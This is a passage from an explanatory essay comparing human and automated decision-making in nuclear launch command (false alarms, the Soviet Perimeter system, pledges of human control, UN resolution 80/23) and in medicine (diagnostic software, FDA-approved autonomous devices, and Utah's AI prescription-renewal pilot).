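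30 − (1 + 3 + 4 + 10) = 12 minutes

to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six, and most published estimates fall somewhere between the two. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, and the same steps would then leave no time at all.

The president can also choose to wait. About half of America's deployed strategic warheads are on submarines, and an enemy can't easily find the ones at sea. Launch under attack mainly protects the land-based missiles, whose silos an enemy can target in advance.

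The president alone decides whether to order a nuclear launch. Two officers then have to turn keys in each underground launch centre, and a prompt launch needs the crew of a second centre to agree.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD), the Pentagon and the bomber and missile headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Warning officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected anything, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

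On 3 June 1980 the screens showed missiles coming from submarines, then many more, and the counts differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers again asked what the sensors were detecting, and again it was nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a communications device. NORAD constantly sent test messages that looked like attack reports with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

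During one of these alarms (accounts differ over which), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 220 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to ring the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the system's control centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed them and that he didn't trust the system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

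Petrov is often called the man who saved the world, which may overstate his role. He had no authority to launch anything, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have wanted more evidence than one satellite system could give. But Petrov's report was the first human judgement on the alarm, and his superiors would have had only minutes to form their own.

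As far as historians know, no national leader was asked to make a decision during any of these alarms. The people with formal authority to launch were asleep or elsewhere, and effective authority lay with duty officers, who could end an alert by declaring the warning false.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Petrov's reasoning was sound as a matter of probability. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *h* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

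*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000, or about once in three years, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. On any given day, the chance of an attack that triggers an alarm is then 0.00000099, and the chance of any alarm, real or false, is about 0.00100099. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that an alarm is real, which is about one in 1,000. Almost all the alarms are false, even though the system is right on 99.9% of quiet days, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

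If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to one in 100, an alarm from the same equipment is about 91% likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous during a confrontation than on a quiet night. September 1983 was a tense month because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on the first.

If a second sensor with the same error rates also gives the alarm on an ordinary day, the chance that the alarm is real rises from one in 1,000 to about one in two, provided the two sensors are independent. In 1979 several command posts had the same alarming picture, but it came from one source, so the additional evidence came from the satellites and radars rather than the extra screens.

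Real warning crews deal with many more ambiguous signals than this example allows. A 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. Software could have learned to dismiss most of these, but nobody has examples of a real attack from which it could learn the difference.

### Perimeter

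The Soviet Union came closest to automating the order itself. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985. The best accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). They describe roughly the following sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on.
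2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shaking, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers give the command, special rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they fly across the country.

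Perimeter automated the gathering of evidence that the leaders were dead and the transmission of the launch order, but it left the final decision to officers. It is less clear how much judgement they had. They would have been underground, out of contact with everyone senior, with a machine indicating that the conditions had been met, and their training presumably favoured launching.

Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Some Russian press accounts describe a system that needs no human operator, and outsiders can't rule out that such a mode existed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but there is no independent evidence of its present condition. Much of the public history depends on the memories of a few veterans. The November 1984 test, in which a command rocket's signal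 launched an intercontinental missile from another site, is better established.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to fire on an uncertain warning, whereas one who trusts the system can switch it on and wait. This is a good argument, and it holds even if the enemy doesn't know the system exists. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it did nothing to deter the Americans from trying to kill the Soviet leadership in a first strike.

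### The proposal for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider an automated system of its own. They said new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic gliders and stealthy cruise missiles, could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They said an AI-based system could do all three in time, using responses the president had chosen in advance.

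Under this plan, the president would keep formal authority but would exercise it months or years before an attack. Britain already has a similar arrangement without the AI. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But a commander who opens one still has to judge whether Britain has really been destroyed, and Lowther and McGiffin wanted the machine to make the equivalent judgement.

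Warning time has probably shrunk less than they suggested. Hypersonic gliders are no faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. They fly lower, so ground radars see them later, but satellites can still detect the launch of the rockets that carry them. Cruise missiles are harder to detect because they are small and don't produce the bright plume of a large rocket.

Other critics replied that the submarines make a fast response unnecessary. If they can retaliate tomorrow, a president gains little by having a machine retaliate in ten minutes, and a system that responds to warnings would respond to false ones too. Perimeter was safer in this respect because it waited for explosions. Shanahan, then at the Pentagon, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adopting AI. In his 2025 article he concludes that the risks of much faster decisions, or of less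 human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

The argument that submarines reduce the need for automation depends on their staying hidden. Shanahan warns that an adversary's AI might learn to find them reliably, along with mobile launchers on land. A president who could no longer count on the submarines would be under more pressure to fire early, which would strengthen the case for automation but also the case for building better submarines.

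### Guns that fire by themselves

Navies long ago let machines decide to fire for one purpose, defending ships against incoming missiles. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can search for a missile, judge whether it is a threat, track it, fire and check whether it has hit, without waiting for a person. The crew chooses whether to put the gun in automatic mode and can order it to hold fire, so they are on the loop.

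Operators of the Phalanx gun have little time to intervene. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer *USS Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

In 1991 the Phalanx gun on *USS Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips released as a decoy and hit the battleship *USS Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target, and the two airmen ejected and survived. Neither accident led to a serious campaign to return the firing decision to a person. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons exempted this kind of local defence from the special review it required for more novel systems.

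A simple comparison of losses explains most of the difference. Let *p* now be the chance that an attack is real once the alarm has sounded. Let *W* be the extra loss from holding fire if it is real, and *F* the loss from firing if it isn't. Firing is the better bet when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*)

If waiting would mean losing a ship and its crew of 300, and a mistake would kill two airmen, the gun should fire whenever *p* is above about 0.7%. If a mistaken nuclear launch would be 1,000 times worse than waiting out a real attack, *p* has to be above 99.9% to justify launching. Even the crisis alarm in the earlier example, at 91%, falls far short.

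The ratio of 1,000 is an assumption, and it would be smaller for a country that could lose its entire arsenal in a first strike. Such a country loses more by waiting, so it has more reason to automate.

### What governments have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised or endorsed some form of human control, according to the Arms Control Association, but their commitments differ. In an August 2022 document, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. As Shanahan points out, that document doesn't mention AI. An early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI repeated the pledge, but the published version left out nuclear weapons.

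Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision, not the warning data it depends on or anything that happens after it. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress focused more on how the decision is carried out, setting a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

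The table compares which parts of the launch sequence each wording covers.

| Statement | Information for the leader | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US and China, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 | No | Implied | Yes |
| US national report, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |

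In a 2026 report for that year's review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Biden administration's October 2022 wording covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. A lawyer could argue that one person somewhere in the warning system would satisfy the 2026 version but not the earlier one. The Arms Control Association treats the policy as unchanged, and the Trump administration probably intended no change.

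In its report to the same conference, Russia promised that human judgement would play "a decisive role" and that the highest leadership would exercise strict oversight. In 2024 Russia had objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. France referred in its report to the 2022 pledge. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for people to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. That wording could reflect concern about disobedient officers as well as about software.

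None of these statements includes a way to verify compliance. A president who has 12 minutes to decide and approves the recommendation on the screen would satisfy most of them.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

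The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although most had already endorsed human control in their own words.

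According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, their reasons mostly concerned the resolution's text and the forum considering it. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more of the risks and to recognise that nuclear states manage and disclose their systems differently.

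The Western objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions AI's potential for verifying disarmament and reducing risk but does not say that AI might improve a warning system. But this is a weak reason to oppose a non-binding demand for something the three governments say they already do. A fuller explanation may be that the resolution covers entire command systems, while their pledge covers only actions "critical" to a decision, and they would decide which actions those are.

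The American vote also fitted a wider change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. The United States said the 2025 resolution risked leading to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare does not report a separate American explanation for the nuclear vote, so the same reason may not have applied.

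Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* reports that India told the Assembly's First Committee that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The article reports no vote on a follow-up resolution. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the five main nuclear powers have helped pay for a UN research centre on AI and security. These countries seem more willing to fund research on the problem than to let the Assembly make demands about it.

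### Catastrophic stakes or the leader's own power

Catastrophic stakes explain the insistence on a human decision better here than they did with trains. Governments that agree on little else all say that a person should decide, and so do more than a hundred states with no nuclear weapons, whose leaders have no launch authority to protect. Unions and civil liability are not factors. Navies that let a gun fire automatically at a missile will not let a computer order a nuclear strike, and an obvious reason is that a mistake could be far worse.

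But high stakes alone should also have led governments to involve more people in the launch decision. Europe's aviation regulator wants two pilots awake to protect a few hundred passengers. The US Air Force requires two officers to launch a missile, but the president alone can order the launch of every missile. Since 2016, members of Congress have introduced bills that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first without a congressional declaration of war, but none has passed. Such a rule would not slow retaliation, so a shortage of time is no argument against it. Presidents have not wanted to share the decision, and Congress has not tried very hard to make them.

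Leaders have been more willing to delegate launch decisions for situations in which they expected to be dead or unreachable. President Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. Britain's letters and Perimeter serve the same purpose in other ways. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole command but provides for a strike to follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify that a machine would order the strike, and Kim may have given his officers instructions instead. Either way, the threat gives an enemy a reason not to kill him.

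These arrangements fit the idea that leaders guard their own power, since each takes effect only when the leader can no longer use it. They fit the stakes explanation less well, because high stakes gave governments a reason both to keep a person in charge and to make sure that the order could go out without him. Acting on a false belief that the capital has been destroyed could kill as many people as acting on a false warning, but governments accepted that risk because they thought being unable to retaliate would also be catastrophic.

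The UN vote is weaker evidence about leaders' motives than it looks. Nuclear states routinely oppose General Assembly resolutions on how they should manage their weapons, and officials who dislike outside inspection would have voted the same way whether or not their leader wanted to protect his authority. The lack of a requirement that a second person approve the leader's launch order is better evidence, because a state could add one without any other country's consent.

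Poor technology is also part of the reason governments keep launch decisions with humans. RSIS notes that there is little data for training an AI system to recognise a nuclear attack and few ways to test such a system. But governments' public commitments to human control don't depend on how good the technology is, which suggests that poor technology is not the main obstacle.

### The information that reaches the president

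A rule that a person must give the launch order does not determine who or what influences that person's decision. Shanahan considers AI's influence on what leaders are told a more complex and less understood problem than automated launch. Banning a machine from launching missiles is fairly easy, but keeping AI out of the information a leader relies on is much harder because so many systems contribute to it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and intelligence sensors, conventional weapons networks and ordinary office software also contribute information.

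Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise reports of Russian troop movements. The summary overstates the danger, and a second system uses the summary to rank threats. By the time a commander briefs the president, the error looks like the agreed view of several sources, and nobody in the room knows that a model wrote the first version. In the probability example, this error would raise *p* from one in a million towards one in 100 without any change to the warning system, making a later false alarm far more convincing.

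Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help, but he acknowledges that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the advice. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. But he quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. Both statements can be true only if much decision support is not counted as part of the formal procedure.

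The problem is older than AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves what her subordinate proposes because she can't examine it. A president with six minutes to decide on a launch has always been close to that position, relying on officers to prepare the options and decide how to describe the warning. AI might change those officers' ability to check a warning by calling the radar stations, as their predecessors did in 1979. ETV Bharat reports that Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that the margin for human judgement was narrowing and that it was difficult to say at which point people lose control.

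### A numerical limit on accidents

Some researchers would replace or supplement the promise of a human in the loop with a limit on risk. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in 2024 that governments should borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations, where engineers must show that the chance of a serious accident is below a set figure. A state would calculate the chance that its whole command system, including the people in it, would cause an accidental launch, and keep that chance below an agreed ceiling.

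Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance that a warhead produces a nuclear explosion in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, below one in a million. This is a precedent for setting a similar limit for command systems, which would have the advantage of counting human error as well as machine error. Under such a limit, an AI tool that helped officers reject false alarms would be welcome, and human approval would not count as a safeguard if a tired officer approved everything.

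Nobody could confirm from experience that the risk of an accidental nuclear launch is below a very low limit. After *n* years without an accidental launch, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Warning systems have existed for some 65 years, so that ceiling is now nearly 5% a year. If governments chose a limit of one in ten million a year, they would need about 30 million years without an accident to confirm it.

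Engineers would have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, multiplying the rates together where several parts must fail at once. This works if the failures are independent. In 1979, one mistake with a training exercise set off a false alarm at several command posts. An analyst who had treated their screens as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of that happening. A shared AI model could likewise cause systems that look separate on a diagram to fail together.

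A ceiling would also allow a government to remove the person if the calculated result were better without human involvement. Europe's aviation regulator accepts in principle that the second pilot could be removed on that basis. The nuclear states have promised human control without that exception, and they would be unlikely to show each other their calculations.

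## Medical decisions and the physician's signature

Medical regulators routinely set tests for how safe a machine must be before it can replace a person's judgment, which no nuclear state has done for launch orders. Since the 1990s, a few medical devices have passed such a test and been used without anyone checking each result. Most medical software still requires sign-off, meaning that its output has no clinical or legal effect until a licensed professional approves it. This is true even for some tasks in which programs matched or beat doctors decades ago.

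### What a signature does

In the United States a doctor's signature has several functions. It shows that a licensed person made the decision, and practising medicine without a licence is generally a crime. It makes a prescription valid, because federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner. It also brings in revenue. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays one fee for recording an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and another, of less than $10, for a physician's written interpretation. Finally, it identifies whom to sue, since the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems the patient has, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

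Even if a program reads medical tracings correctly, its maker still needs a state's permission to practise, federal authority to order drugs, payment from insurers and someone to answer for mistakes in court. States, the federal government, insurers and courts can each keep the doctor in place without the others' agreement.

A signature is weak evidence that the doctor thought hard about the case. A doctor who approves forty prescription renewals between appointments signs each one the same way as a doctor who has just examined the patient.

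### Early programs that matched doctors

In 1972 Timothy de Dombal, a surgeon in Leeds, and his colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. Their program reached the right diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient did so in 79.6%. The program gave each disease *D* a score:

*P*(*D*) × *P*(*s*₁ | *D*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *D*) × …

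Here *P*(*D*) is the share of such patients who have the disease, and each later term is how often a symptom *s* occurs in people who have it. Suppose 30% of patients have appendicitis and 70% have pain that will settle by itself. Pain that moves to the lower right affects 60% of the appendicitis patients and 10% of the others, and tense abdominal muscles affect 70% and 20%. A patient with both signs scores 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 for appendicitis and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014 for pain that will settle, so appendicitis is nine times as likely. The method worked well even though the multiplication wrongly assumes that symptoms are independent of each other within a disease.

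A doctor still had to feel the abdomen, question the patient and enter the findings, so the program saved the hospital no labour. Its probabilities came from patients in Leeds, and it was less accurate in some other places. In a larger trial, which Adams and colleagues reported in 1986, some 250 doctors at eight centres used the program with 16,737 patients, and the accuracy of their first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Part of the gain came from standard forms, which made doctors ask the right questions, and from feedback on their results, both of which hospitals could adopt without giving a computer any authority.

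MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. Victor Yu and colleagues tested it on ten cases of meningitis and published the results in 1979. They collected treatment plans from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts judged the plans without knowing which came from the computer. They found MYCIN's plan acceptable in 65% of their judgements and the best specialist's in 62.5%. Each set of plans received 80 judgements, so the difference was 52 to 50, effectively a tie, though matching specialists was still remarkable for a program of that age.

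No hospital used MYCIN routinely. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, because hospital records weren't in a form the program could read, and a busy doctor could phone a colleague in less time. MYCIN was too inconvenient to test whether fear of lawsuits, which people often say kept such programs out of use, would eventually have done so.

Neither obstacle applies to electrocardiograms. The software takes the signal directly from the patient and prints a suggested reading within seconds. Programmers began developing such software in the late 1950s, and a doctor still confirms the reading. In 1991 Jos Willems and colleagues compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 tracings from people whose condition they had established by other means. The typical program classified 69.7% correctly and the typical cardiologist 76.3%, though the best programs were nearly as accurate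 as the best cardiologists.

Software's errors in reading electrocardiograms were a reason to keep a doctor involved, but doctors don't always correct them. In 2004, Frank Bogun and colleagues reviewed 2,298 electrocardiograms that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke, and found that 19% of the labels were wrong. For about a quarter of the patients with a wrong label, the doctor who ordered the test didn't correct it, and some of these patients received drugs they didn't need.

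An experienced doctor can confirm an electrocardiogram tracing very quickly, so removing the doctor would save only a few dollars. The payment rules may soon change. In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed a separate category for software that performs a clinical service, with 21 billing codes, including codes for programs that read electrocardiograms, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm adds that federal payment experiments have mostly not addressed who may deliver care and under what supervision.

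### AutoPap, Sedasys and IDx-DR

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has approved a few machines that take over a professional's decision. Three of them fared very differently.

| | AutoPap | Sedasys | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision | 1998 | 2013, after a refusal in 2010 | 2018 |
| What it did by itself | Passed up to a quarter of cervical slides as normal | Reduced or stopped a sedative | Diagnosed diabetic eye disease |
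| Whose work it threatened | Laboratory technicians | Anaesthetists | Few people's |
| Who answered for its errors | Mainly the laboratory | Mainly the doctor and hospital | The maker, for the diagnosis |
| Time to catch an error | Often years | Minutes | Often months |

AutoPap scanned slides of cervical cells and ranked them by how likely they were to contain something abnormal. A laboratory could file the lowest-ranked 25% as normal without anyone looking at them. This didn't change which slides a doctor had to sign, because American laboratories already let technicians report normal slides on their own and required a pathologist's signature only on abnormal ones. Human screening was also a modest standard, because a technician could legally screen up to 100 slides a day and sometimes missed cancers. A rival machine that the FDA approved in 2003 chose 22 spots on each slide for a technician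 to examine, so a person again looked at every slide.

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys delivered propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to fairly healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar examinations. The medical team set the dose. The machine tracked breathing and blood oxygen, checked whether the patient squeezed a handset when asked, and cut the dose at signs of trouble. In a company trial with 1,000 patients, blood oxygen fell less with Sedasys than with the usual sedatives. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, and the FDA eventually approved it on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. According to a 2015 *Washington Post* report, Sedasys cost about $150 a procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost up to $2,000. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after weak sales.

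Anaesthetists' opposition probably hurt Sedasys, but the machine had other problems. It could provide only light to moderate sedation, and many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation, which requires an anaesthetist. Insurers also tended to pay the anaesthetist separately, so a clinic that bought the machine bore the cost while someone else got the saving. A gastroenterologist was in the room throughout, so Sedasys took less authority from doctors than the other devices on the list, but it still did not survive.

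IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software advises either a visit to an eye specialist or a retest in 12 months. No doctor interprets the images first. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and had usable results for 819. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

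About 24% of the people in the trial had the disease. In a group of 1,000 similar patients, 240 would have it, and the software would catch 209 of them and miss 31. Of the 760 healthy people, it would clear 689 and send 71 to a specialist unnecessarily. Someone has to be responsible for the missed cases, and the company accepted liability for the diagnosis and carried malpractice insurance. It reasoned that a family doctor who can't read a retinal image shouldn't be responsible for reading it. A company that has measured its error rate in a trial can estimate how much accepting liability will cost. The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar view in 2019, when it adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should be liable for how those systems perform.

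IDx-DR also faced very little opposition. Roughly half of Americans with diabetes were not having the yearly eye examination that guidelines recommend, so the software mostly did work that nobody was doing, and every positive result brought eye specialists a patient. But permission and accepted liability did not create much demand. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of automated eye test by mid-2023, though more than 30 million Americans had diabetes. A clinic still had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time for the test during the visit.

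Sedasys also leaves less time to catch an error than the others do. If AutoPap passes an abnormal slide as normal, the woman will usually have another smear before a cancer develops, and patients cleared by IDx-DR are told to return in a year. A sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. It was therefore reasonable for the FDA to require an anaesthetist nearby, but that requirement removed much of the reason to buy the machine.

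### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could replace one of them. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and the software reduced their reading workload by 44%.

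Detecting more cancers can be a misleading measure of better screening, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. A better measure is how many cancers appear between screenings, since many of those are cancers the screening missed. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that screening with the software was not much worse.

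The MASAI breast-screening trial is close to the experiment that aviation has been unable to run on removing the second pilot. A screening programme can give thousands of women one reader instead of two, count the missed cancers within a couple of years and stop if the results are bad. But MASAI always kept at least one radiologist, so it doesn't show what would happen with none. That radiologist also saw the software's score, so automation bias may have affected the reading.

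An earlier Swedish study came a little closer to that question. Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and a program read mammograms from 55,581 women. The program alone would have led to 246 detected cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together. But radiologists still discussed each suspicious examination before recalling anyone, so the result supports using software as a first reader and provides little evidence about letting it decide whom to recall.

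Some software does read scans alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it rates them as very likely to be normal and leaves the others to a radiologist. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers in programmes that screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. A suspicious X-ray leads to a laboratory test, so the software doesn't make the final diagnosis. Many countries with these programmes have very few radiologists, and requiring one to sign every X-ray would often mean that nobody got screened.

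### How a prescription renewal works in Utah

Utah went further by suspending the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed people. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive regulations for companies testing AI. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, in October 2025, and Doctronic's prescription renewal service went live that December. The Utah Department of Commerce called Doctronic the "first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" when it announced the service on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The senator who had sponsored the law said in the announcement that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

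A renewal works roughly as follows, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and, for what the patient does first, Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026):

1. The patient confirms being in Utah, names the drug and a pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4.
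2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient's identity.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
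5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacy receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid painkiller. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and some blood thinners. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and they must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

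Doctors withdraw in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the pilot starts near level 5 and moves to about level 7 in phase two, when a patient may already have taken the pills by the time a doctor looks. In phase three, no doctor sees most of the renewals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Politico reported that doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews than the agreement requires.

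The agreement keeps the doctor's name on the prescription. Utah's licensing division promised not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. A clinician can therefore be named as the prescriber without having made any decision about the prescription. The name presumably still helps because pharmacies and insurers expect one. The clinician retains formal authority but hardly any effective authority, and the state put this arrangement in writing in advance.

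### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician. But in its terms of service, the company told patients that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship, and that damages could not exceed $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the limit would be $200.

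The waiver binds only the licensing division, which agreed not to take enforcement action, and an injured patient keeps every ordinary legal remedy. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind the software has the same responsibility as a signing doctor, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

Utah tried to settle the question of liability before the courts did. On 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic delete its malpractice disclaimer and, for prescription renewals, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship and lift the damages cap. It reasoned that the company was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. IDx, which had offered to accept liability for its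 diagnoses, had a trial that measured how often its software was wrong. Before its launch, Doctronic had only a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its software chose the same treatment plan as clinicians 99.2% of the time. Urgent-care visits usually concern new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the software can decide whether a patient should stay on the same blood thinner for another three months.

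### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results from the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

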